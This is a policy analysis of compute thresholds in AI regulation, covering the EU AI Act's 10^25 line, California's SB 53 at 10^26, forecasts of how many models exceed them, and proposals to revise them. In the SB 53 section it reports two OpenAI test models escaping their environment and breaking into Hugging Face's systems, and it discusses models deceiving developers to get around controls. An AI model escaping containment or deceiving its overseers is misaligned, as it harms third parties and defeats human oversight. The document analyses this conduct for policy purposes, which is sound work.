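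This evidence supports using training compute to identify models that might be dangerous, but not to rank them. The prediction from pretraining loss works only when the amount of reinforcement learning is known, and a regulator who sees only total training compute cannot tell how the developer split it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A strong pretrained model can also take fewer than 10^25 operations to train, as DeepSeek-V3 took a third of that.

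### Proposals to govern inference

*Beyond Training* keeps compute thresholds as a first screen and examines what governments could do once a model is in use. As an illustration, it suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers once might take only 10^24 if the model reasons longer or makes many attempts. It classifies 20 ways to govern inference as monitoring, verification or enforcement. One is to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour.

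Many of the proposals would rely on cloud companies, which already rent out chips for training and could identify their customers and keep records. This is harder for inference because a large training run has one customer using thousands of chips for weeks, whereas inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many sent by software. Checking these requests also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that recording the size of a training run does not.

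For 15 of the 20 mechanisms, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology, though this does not mean that the mechanism would work as regulation. The study considers four types of adversary: developers, companies that run models, users, and people who modify a model after its release. It finds no mechanism adequate against a company that runs models and has the resources of a state. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, although controls on the platform that runs it may survive.

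The ratings are based on evidence from four commercial providers and do not cover models that people run on their own computers. Someone who downloads a distilled reasoning model can therefore avoid both the training threshold and most of the proposed controls on inference.

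## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The AI Act has a fixed threshold and three ways to correct it. A developer can argue that a model above 10^25 operations does not belong in the strictest category. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can put a model below the threshold into that category, and it can change the threshold without a new law. The threshold is still 10^25 three years after legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023.

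### How the Act classifies a model

The strictest category is for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The legal standard therefore changes as the most advanced models improve, but the 10^25 threshold does not. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the standard does not refer to a fixed level of capability.

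Article 52, as given in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total number of operations before pretraining starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption in the same notification. It has to show that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk, using test results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts from scaling laws. The furniture chain in the earlier example, with a weak assistant trained on 2 × 10^25 operations, could probably do this by showing that its model scores far below the leading ones. A developer can't rebut the presumption by pointing to safeguards, because the Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone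 has to manage. The duties apply while the Commission decides, and a developer that succeeds has to notify it again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it must consider. The first three in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. The others are the kinds of input and output, test results, reach in the European market, and number of users. From six months after designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider but must give new reasons.

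On a literal reading of Article 51, a model that matches the most capable models belongs in the strictest category, however little compute it took to train. But the Commission left the tests for such a match to later rules. Until it adopts them, a developer has to notify the Commission only if its model passes 10^25 operations or if it heavily modifies a model already in the category. Designation is therefore weak in practice, because the Commission has to discover any other strong model itself.

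Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object. They can extend this to six months, about as long as the 180-day wait that slowed changes to American export controls. Unlike NIST's key lengths, the European threshold has no expiry date, so it stays the same if the Commission does not act.

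### The duties and their enforcement

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Open-source developers are normally exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless their model poses systemic risk.

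These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can examine models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What counts as training compute

The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines of July 2025, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the operations a model uses to generate private training data, even for examples the developer later discards.

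The guidelines exclude failed experiments, safety tests and the separate models that grade attempts during reinforcement learning. They count every operation equally, whereas the American export formula of the 1990s gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers.

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters and then has it write practice solutions, half of which are good enough to train on.

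| Activity | Calculation | Operations | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 200 billion × 7 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing practice solutions | 2 × 200 billion × 1 trillion tokens | 4 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Training on the better half | 6 × 200 billion × 0.5 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Failed experiments | | 2 × 10^24 | No |
| Training a grading model | | 3 × 10^23 | No |
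| Safety tests | | 1 × 10^23 | No |

The company has used 1.18 × 10^25 operations in all, but its legal count is 9.4 × 10^24, so it does not have to notify the Commission. After releasing the model, it decides to repeat the practice step, which adds 10^24 operations. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main pretraining run starts as work on the same model. The count therefore rises to 1.04 × 10^25, and the company has two weeks from its decision to notify the Commission.

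The Commission accepts any compute estimate that the developer believes is accurate within 30%, so if a developer reports 9.4 × 10^24 operations, the true figure could be as high as 1.2 × 10^25.

The count leaves out most of the computation involved in distillation. A developer has to include the operations a teacher model uses to write private examples for the student, but not those used to train the teacher. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, described how a company could exploit this by training a teacher with more than 10^25 operations, never offering it in the EU, and selling Europeans only a student that took fewer operations to train. Harned noted that this might still fail because the Act also allows models to be classified by capability.

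### The lower indicator and the one-third rule

The guidelines also use a lower number, 10^23 operations, as an indicator of which models are general-purpose. A model trained with more than this normally qualifies if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 operations.

The draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the number after deciding that several of its reference models came from academic and non-profit researchers, whom the Act was not meant to cover. It then calculated the compute for eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23.

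That calculation depends on how developers currently train models. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with a billion parameters would take 1.2 × 10^20 operations, about 1/800 of the indicator's 10^23. The Commission's examples are much higher because developers now train small models on trillions of tokens to make them cheap to run. If that practice changes, 10^23 operations will no longer correspond to a billion parameters.

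A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model in the example, with 1.04 × 10^25 operations, the limit is about 3.5 × 10^24. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

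The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same extra data takes more compute in a larger model. It acknowledged that few modifications in 2025 were large enough to exceed the limit. Cursor's Composer 1.5 probably would, because its post-training reportedly took more compute than the original pretraining. But a modification that uses well under a third of the original model's training compute can still matter a great deal. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took at most a fifth of the pretraining compute, so another company could teach an open model to reason just as well without becoming responsible for it.

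### How many models will pass 10^25

Kumar and Manning made their forecast by estimating how much compute the whole industry would have and then dividing it among models:

1. Total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. Developers use 40% of it to train models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to research.
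3. The largest model of each year takes between 5% and 50% of the training compute. A smaller share leaves room for more developers to train at that scale.
4. Models of different sizes share the compute in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

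| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI had found 24 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, almost exactly the median forecast. The latest solid count is about 30, from April 2025, and a straight line between the median forecasts for 2024 and 2025 gives 29 for that date. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual number fell within the 90% range, but this is a weak test because they built the forecast using data from those years.

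The forecast for 2028 is much less certain. It could be too low because the database behind it includes only notable models, or too high because leading developers have recently made progress without continually enlarging their training runs, as with GPT-5.

The number of models the Act covers will differ again, because some Chinese models are not available in Europe and some image and video models may not count as general-purpose. The Commission would also count several releases as one model if the same developer built them on one pretraining run. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on GPT-4o, so all four would count as one model. However, companies that modify models could add to the total.

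### Errors in both directions

In the median forecast, 32 new models pass 10^25 in 2026, but only about 15 of them are within a factor of ten of the largest training run. It is hard to call all the others "the most advanced models". The Act treats rebuttal as an exception, but if the forecast is right, rebuttal could become routine, with developers filing evidence that their models are ordinary and Commission staff checking it.

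The same threshold also excludes capable models. Suppose a capability took exactly 10^25 operations in December 2023. If the compute needed has fallen threefold a year, it now takes about 3.7 × 10^23. If it has fallen sixfold a year, it takes 4.6 × 10^22, which is below even the indicator for general-purpose models.

The threshold does not fail by the Act's own standard if it misses a model that only matches the best of 2023, because that model is no longer among the most advanced. But if the model can help someone attack a hospital's computers, better models do not make it safer unless defenders use them.

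The threshold misses some models even by that standard. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 on a mathematics exam within months of o1's release, using well under half the threshold's compute. Developers can also combine models. Harned describes a system of six openly available models that outperformed GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of how well models follow instructions. The Act counts compute separately for each model, and it is unclear how it would treat the combination.

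### The position in late 2026

The Commission has considered changing the threshold since at least the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, was among the experts who supported a revision.

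By February 2026 the Commission had set its priorities for the year in an internal document, which gave low priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. A review of the compute threshold was among the priorities, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 operations in the following months.

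Legislators themselves could have changed the threshold in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law of July 2026 that amended the AI Act, but they left it as it was. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the AI Act as of 27 July 2026, marks changes made by the Omnibus and shows none in that article. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, legislators used the Omnibus mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028.

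It is unclear whether the Commission has yet designated a model below the threshold or accepted a rebuttal. Work on alternatives to compute is at an early stage. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has set up a pool of experts to advise on classifying models. The guidelines mention that benchmarks might eventually be used to decide whether a model is general-purpose, but give no date.

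The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). At the median forecast, there would be about two models per person at the end of 2026 and between four and five by the end of 2028. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, criticized enforcement for not being at the level it should be.

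### Whether to raise the number

The best argument for a higher threshold comes from the Commission's own account of the threshold's purpose. In its questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission described models with systemic risk as the work of a handful of companies and said it might update the threshold so that it continues to single out the most advanced models. A threshold that dozens of models pass no longer does that, and each model that doesn't belong takes up staff time that the Commission could spend on one that does.

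But raising the threshold tenfold would delay the growth in the number of covered models by only about two years. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, about the same as the 77 above 10^25 at the end of 2026. They suggest instead keeping more models in scope, hiring more regulators and lightening the duties for models that pose less risk.

The main argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 is that wrongly including a model is easier to correct than wrongly excluding one. A developer whose weak model is above the threshold knows it and has every reason to ask for an exemption, while one whose strong model is below it has no reason to come forward. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and it is acceptable for such a filter to catch too many. Being caught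 is a greater burden in the EU, however, because the full duties apply from the start rather than only after closer scrutiny.

Raising the threshold would make more sense if the Commission had a working system for finding and designating strong models below it, but in early 2026 the Commission postponed the criteria for doing so. If it raised the threshold first, it would stop receiving notifications from developers about models between the old and new thresholds, and would have little to replace them with.

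## The American threshold of 10^26 operations and the strong models below it

American officials and legislators have repeatedly used 10^26 operations as a regulatory threshold since 2023. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some of the strongest, took less compute than that to train. California's SB 53 is now the main law with this threshold, and no state agency has the power to change it.

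### From the 2023 order to the state laws

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to tell the government about the run, how it protected the model from theft and the results of safety tests. Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a lower threshold of 10^23. The order also covered any data centre capable of 10^20 operations a second, which could reach 10^26 in about 12 days. These numbers were provisional, because the order told the Commerce Department to set its own and keep them up to date.

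Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold was about five times that, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, probably before any model on sale had crossed the threshold. Earlier that month, the outgoing administration had used the same number to identify "controlled models" in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules, as Kumar and Manning note. The Commerce Department abandoned the framework in May 2025.

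California's legislature had meanwhile passed SB 1047. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), the bill would have required developers to test their largest models, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut the models down promptly. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The cost test would have become less accurate over time. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and would buy twice as many 2.1 years later, so the minimum size of a covered run would have kept rising while strong models needed less and less compute.

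Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the debate, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but much lighter duties. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

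| Rule | Test besides 10^26 operations | Who could change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | None | Commerce Department |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Training cost above $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
| SB 53 (in force since 2026) | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | The legislature |

New York and Illinois have since passed laws of the same kind. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the other two. Unlike California's law, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. This would have covered some student models trained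 from large teachers without counting the teacher's compute again for each student. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

### The two tests in SB 53

Under California's SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws). A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

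SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 35 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^25 operations, and then uses 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.04 × 10^26, so the model is covered, but it wouldn't be if the law counted only pretraining. SB 53 doesn't specify whether to count the operations used to generate synthetic training data, which the European Commission's guidelines include.

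| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | All the time, with a review every year |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | On releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large developers | On the same releases |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Normally every three months |
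| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | All the time |

A smaller developer's transparency report contains little more than basic product information: a website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Only large developers also have to disclose information about the model's dangers.

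The duties apply only to a developer's models above the compute threshold, and their extent depends on its revenue. If a large company has one model above 10^26 operations and four strong models below it, its framework has to cover only the one above. It does not have to produce transparency reports on the other four, and in AGORA's text, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving such models. An earlier version of the bill was broader, and one of the amendments that narrowed it excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

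Large companies usually publish safety reports on their strong models even when the law does not require it, so a mandate matters most when a company would prefer not to write one. SB 53's preamble describes safety frameworks as an established voluntary practice, but adds that not every developer's reporting is consistent or sufficient.

The revenue test also leaves gaps. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product has almost no revenue, so it would escape the heavier duties even if it trained the strongest model in the world. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that companies will stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid the $500 million limit. The legislature acknowledged in the preamble that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that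 more legislation may then be needed.

### How California can change the number

According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill would have let the Government Operations Agency set a new compute threshold by regulation from 2027. The original definition would have stayed in force until the agency did so. In July 2025, SB 53 still gave the Attorney General a similar power to update the definition of a "large developer" through rulemaking, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The September 2025 amendments removed this power to address opponents' concerns.

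A yearly report replaced it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and advise the legislature on any changes. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official register entry, sets no end date for this duty. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold stays the same unless the legislature passes a bill.

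Moses explains that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators agree to treat them as urgent. If the first report arrives on time and the legislature acts on it in 2027, the new threshold would normally apply from January 2028, when the 10^26 figure would be more than four years old. The 180-day wait that kept American export limits out of date was about half as long as the roughly one-year delay between the recommendation and the change. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, it would fall by that much during the delay.

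The department has to recommend a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". It must also consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can check it (California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). Compute is simpler to use than test scores and easier for a developer to predict before training, so these criteria favour keeping some compute test even if the current threshold is wrong. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, six months before the most important evidence about the threshold appeared.

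### Anthropic's disclosure

That evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan said that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress. Many of the models used "considerably less", as quoted in backslashN. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, so the models are below the threshold as SB 53 counts operations, at least for the stages named in the law.

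Anthropic gave no figure for any single model. In a reply to backslashN's post, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, the company's most capable models, having used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov thinks the models below the threshold probably include several versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8. The statement does not cover Anthropic's unreleased models or models from other companies.

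Nesov's reply also shows how hard it is to check a compute count from outside. Nesov had estimated that pretraining the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and revised the estimate after the disclosure.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
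| Compute, 6ND | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Both guesses are plausible given Anthropic's prices and the cost of running chips, but one is above the threshold and the other is below it. Kaplan says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. A state official who relied on them would have thought that SB 53 covered models it does not. SB 53 relies on the developer's own figure, and Anthropic guards such details closely, as its redactions to METR's assessment show.

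Distillation, as well as better methods, may explain part of the reduction in compute. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 gets some of its ability from distillation from a larger Mythos model. If that is right, much of the relevant compute went into the larger model, and a regulator who saw only the count for Opus 4.8 would underestimate the compute a newcomer would need to train a similar model from scratch. SB 53 would still cover the larger model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. But if Anthropic had released only Opus 4.8, the state would have received no transparency report on either model.

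The most dangerous capabilities may still take more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 and that methods discovered since then cut the operations needed to about a third. A developer with those methods would need roughly 10^26 operations to match it. If that is right, the threshold still barely covers a model of that strength, and the next improvement in methods will put such a model below the threshold.

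### How long 10^26 marked the frontier

The answer depends on when the clock starts.

| Event | Date | Months after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 sets the threshold | October 2023 | 0 |
| DeepSeek's R1 matches o1 in mathematics with about 4 × 10^24 operations | January 2025 | 15 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4.5, probably above 10^26 | February 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5, possibly below 10^26 | August 2025 | 21 |
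| Anthropic releases frontier models below 10^26 | During 2026 | 26 to 37 |

The 10^26 threshold stayed accurate for between 26 and 37 months, counting from the order to the first frontier models that a developer has confirmed were below it. The range is wide because Anthropic did not say which of its 2026 models its confirmation covered.

This overstates how long the threshold worked, because every leading model was below it for the first 16 months. R1's release is a poor date for the threshold's failure for the same reason, since o1 was probably below 10^26 too. The threshold could separate frontier models from the rest only once some frontier models had passed it, which probably first happened with GPT-4.5. It then worked for 10 to 21 months, until the first confirmed exceptions, or for about five months if GPT-5 took fewer than 10^26 operations.

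The formula for a threshold's lifetime gives a similar result. GPT-4.5 probably took around 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. If the compute needed for its level of capability fell threefold a year, a developer could match it with 10^26 operations after a year. If it fell sixfold a year, this would take seven months, and if it fell sixtyfold, three months. SB 53 took effect ten months after GPT-4.5 came out, so its threshold may already have been out of date by then.

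### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident, although no law required it to.

It would be easy to blame the compute threshold, but the evidence points elsewhere. Pho reports that, according to the state, the incident did not meet SB 53's *reporting* threshold. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

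- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nobody has reported anything on that scale at Hugging Face. That leaves only deception, and the developer could dispute whether the model deceived anyone and whether the episode showed an increased risk of catastrophe. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in 2025 that late amendments limited some of these categories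 to incidents that actually cause harm, which is most likely why the law didn't apply.

Another explanation is that the models were unreleased. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI owed no transparency report on unreleased models, since that duty begins with release. But the lack of a release explains much less about the missing incident report, because SB 53 requires reports on incidents with any frontier model, and the state's reporting form has to ask whether the incident involved internal use. A model partway through training may be an exception, because the definition covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and an unfinished one may not have used that many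 yet.

OpenAI would also have had no duty to report anything the two models did if training them took fewer than 10^26 operations. But even if a model well above that threshold had done the same thing, OpenAI would not have had to report it as long as it caused no deaths, injuries or enormous losses.

California's own proposals are mostly about reporting and oversight before release. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, was published on 18 November and recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). It also recommends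 that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. If the legislature agrees, fewer duties will depend on whether a model has passed 10^26 operations.

### The proposal to lower the threshold

Anthropic wants a federal law for large developers with a threshold of 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked that number on 30 November 2026. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27 operations, so a threshold a hundred times lower would burden start-ups and independent developers with rules meant for much stronger systems. In his view, rich companies could absorb the cost more easily, which would give them an advantage over smaller rivals.

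Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, were trained with less than a tenth of Sacks's figure of 10^27 operations. Sacks may still be right about the very largest runs. Nesov guesses that the model Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. But a threshold set with only such runs in mind would miss most of the strong models that people already use.

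Sacks's claim about how many developers can reach 10^25 is better supported. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for such a run at about $7 million in 2024. At their rate of improvement, it would now cost about $3 million, which a start-up can afford. Kumar and Manning's median forecast has 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026, compared with 24 above 10^26. Even 77 is probably too low. Epoch AI notes that such counts miss more models as a threshold falls further behind the frontier. Developers of smaller models are less likely to publish details, and researchers are less likely to list the models as notable.

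A test of company size would answer most of this objection. Under a revenue limit like California's, a start-up with $20 million in sales could train a model with 10^25 operations without taking on a large developer's duties. The test would be less help to established companies outside the AI industry. The furniture chain with the weak assistant, for example, would have the same duties as Anthropic if it had $5 billion in sales.

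The charge that the rule would favour Anthropic is harder to assess. Most of the company's recent models fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations, and lowering it to 10^25 would probably cover many of them, so Anthropic is asking for more regulation of its own products. But it already employs people to write safety reports, while a smaller rival just above the revenue limit might have to hire them.

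The stronger objection to a threshold of 10^25 is that it would not stay accurate for long either. A capability that takes 5 × 10^25 operations today would fall below it in about 18 months if the compute required fell by a factor of three each year, and in 11 months if it fell by a factor of six. A threshold of 10^25 would already have failed to cover DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, almost two years before Anthropic's proposal. A lower threshold also would not have made the Hugging Face incident reportable under SB 53 unless the legislature had changed what counts as an incident.

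A federal threshold would probably affect California's too. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to align its recommended definitions with any federal law, as far as the state law's purposes allow. If Congress adopted 10^25, the department would have good reason to recommend the same number in its next yearly report.

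## The case for a compute line and proposals to keep it current

Anthropic and David Sacks disagree about which number an American law should use. Other critics think no fixed number of operations can work for long. Defenders reply that a threshold only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not measure danger exactly. At least seven proposals would update or replace compute thresholds, and most would fix one kind of failure but leave another.

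### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would use compute thresholds to show regulators which models might cause large-scale harm and to make companies spend money on understanding those risks. The safeguards each model needs should then depend on tests of that model. A government may demand precautions from every developer whose model exceeds the threshold, but it should be able to lift them if the model turns out to be harmless. In their view, most AI rules should not depend on compute at all.

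Supporters of a compute threshold accept that capability tests and risk estimates are better guides to danger than compute. But they argue that a first filter has to work before there is a finished model to test, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same point.

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, criticized this approach in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed thresholds "shortsighted". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a guide for policymakers, compares compute thresholds with those that doctors use for low birth weight and aviation authorities use for the risk of hitting obstacles near airports.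 Both of those rest on a direct and well-documented link between the measurement and the harm. If the link between compute and harm keeps changing, officials cannot use data on past models to decide where to set the threshold.

Cohere's examples are weaker than its argument. It points out that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beats the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. But thresholds are set in operations, not parameters, and Falcon used only about five times as much compute as the small Llama because Meta trained the Llama on so much text. Both models are also well below every threshold in this debate, so neither shows that a filter at 10^25 operations would fail.

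Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. This answers only part of the criticism, because a threshold used as a filter can still work when compute is loosely linked to risk, but not when that link has shifted so far that dangerous models fall below the threshold. Cohere's own remedies include thresholds that change over time, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They differ mainly on whether governments will update the thresholds soon enough, and the history of American export limits supports the critics.

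Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that a threshold gives AI developers another reason to use less compute, which they already try to do because it is a cost. He contrasts this with the Dodd-Frank Act, an American law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which puts stricter rules on larger banks. That can work because banks generally want to grow. Ball also sees no good way to update the threshold. Raising it would leave only the largest companies covered, and they already test their models, while a fixed number would eventually cover much of the industry.

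A compute threshold may add little to developers' incentive to use less compute. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a developer that cuts a run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 10^26 without losing performance saves about $14 million in chip rental, regardless of the law. But this supports Ball's main point, since models will then fall below the threshold even if no developer is trying to avoid it. Ball would still keep reporting requirements for the very largest runs, which is close to using compute as a first filter. The main disagreement is over whether heavier duties should follow.

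### How much accuracy a filter needs

Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, and 10 of them could help someone carry out a serious attack. A regulator can choose between two thresholds:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 40 | 12 |
| Dangerous models covered | 9 | 7 |
| Harmless models covered | 31 | 5 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 3 |

The low threshold can be worth using even though more than three-quarters of the models above it are harmless, which makes it look much less accurate than the high one. Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches two more dangerous models and requires 28 more reviews. If a review costs $500,000, each additional dangerous model caught costs $7 million. That is worth paying if each of those two models would otherwise have had more than a 0.7% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and if a review would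 have prevented it.

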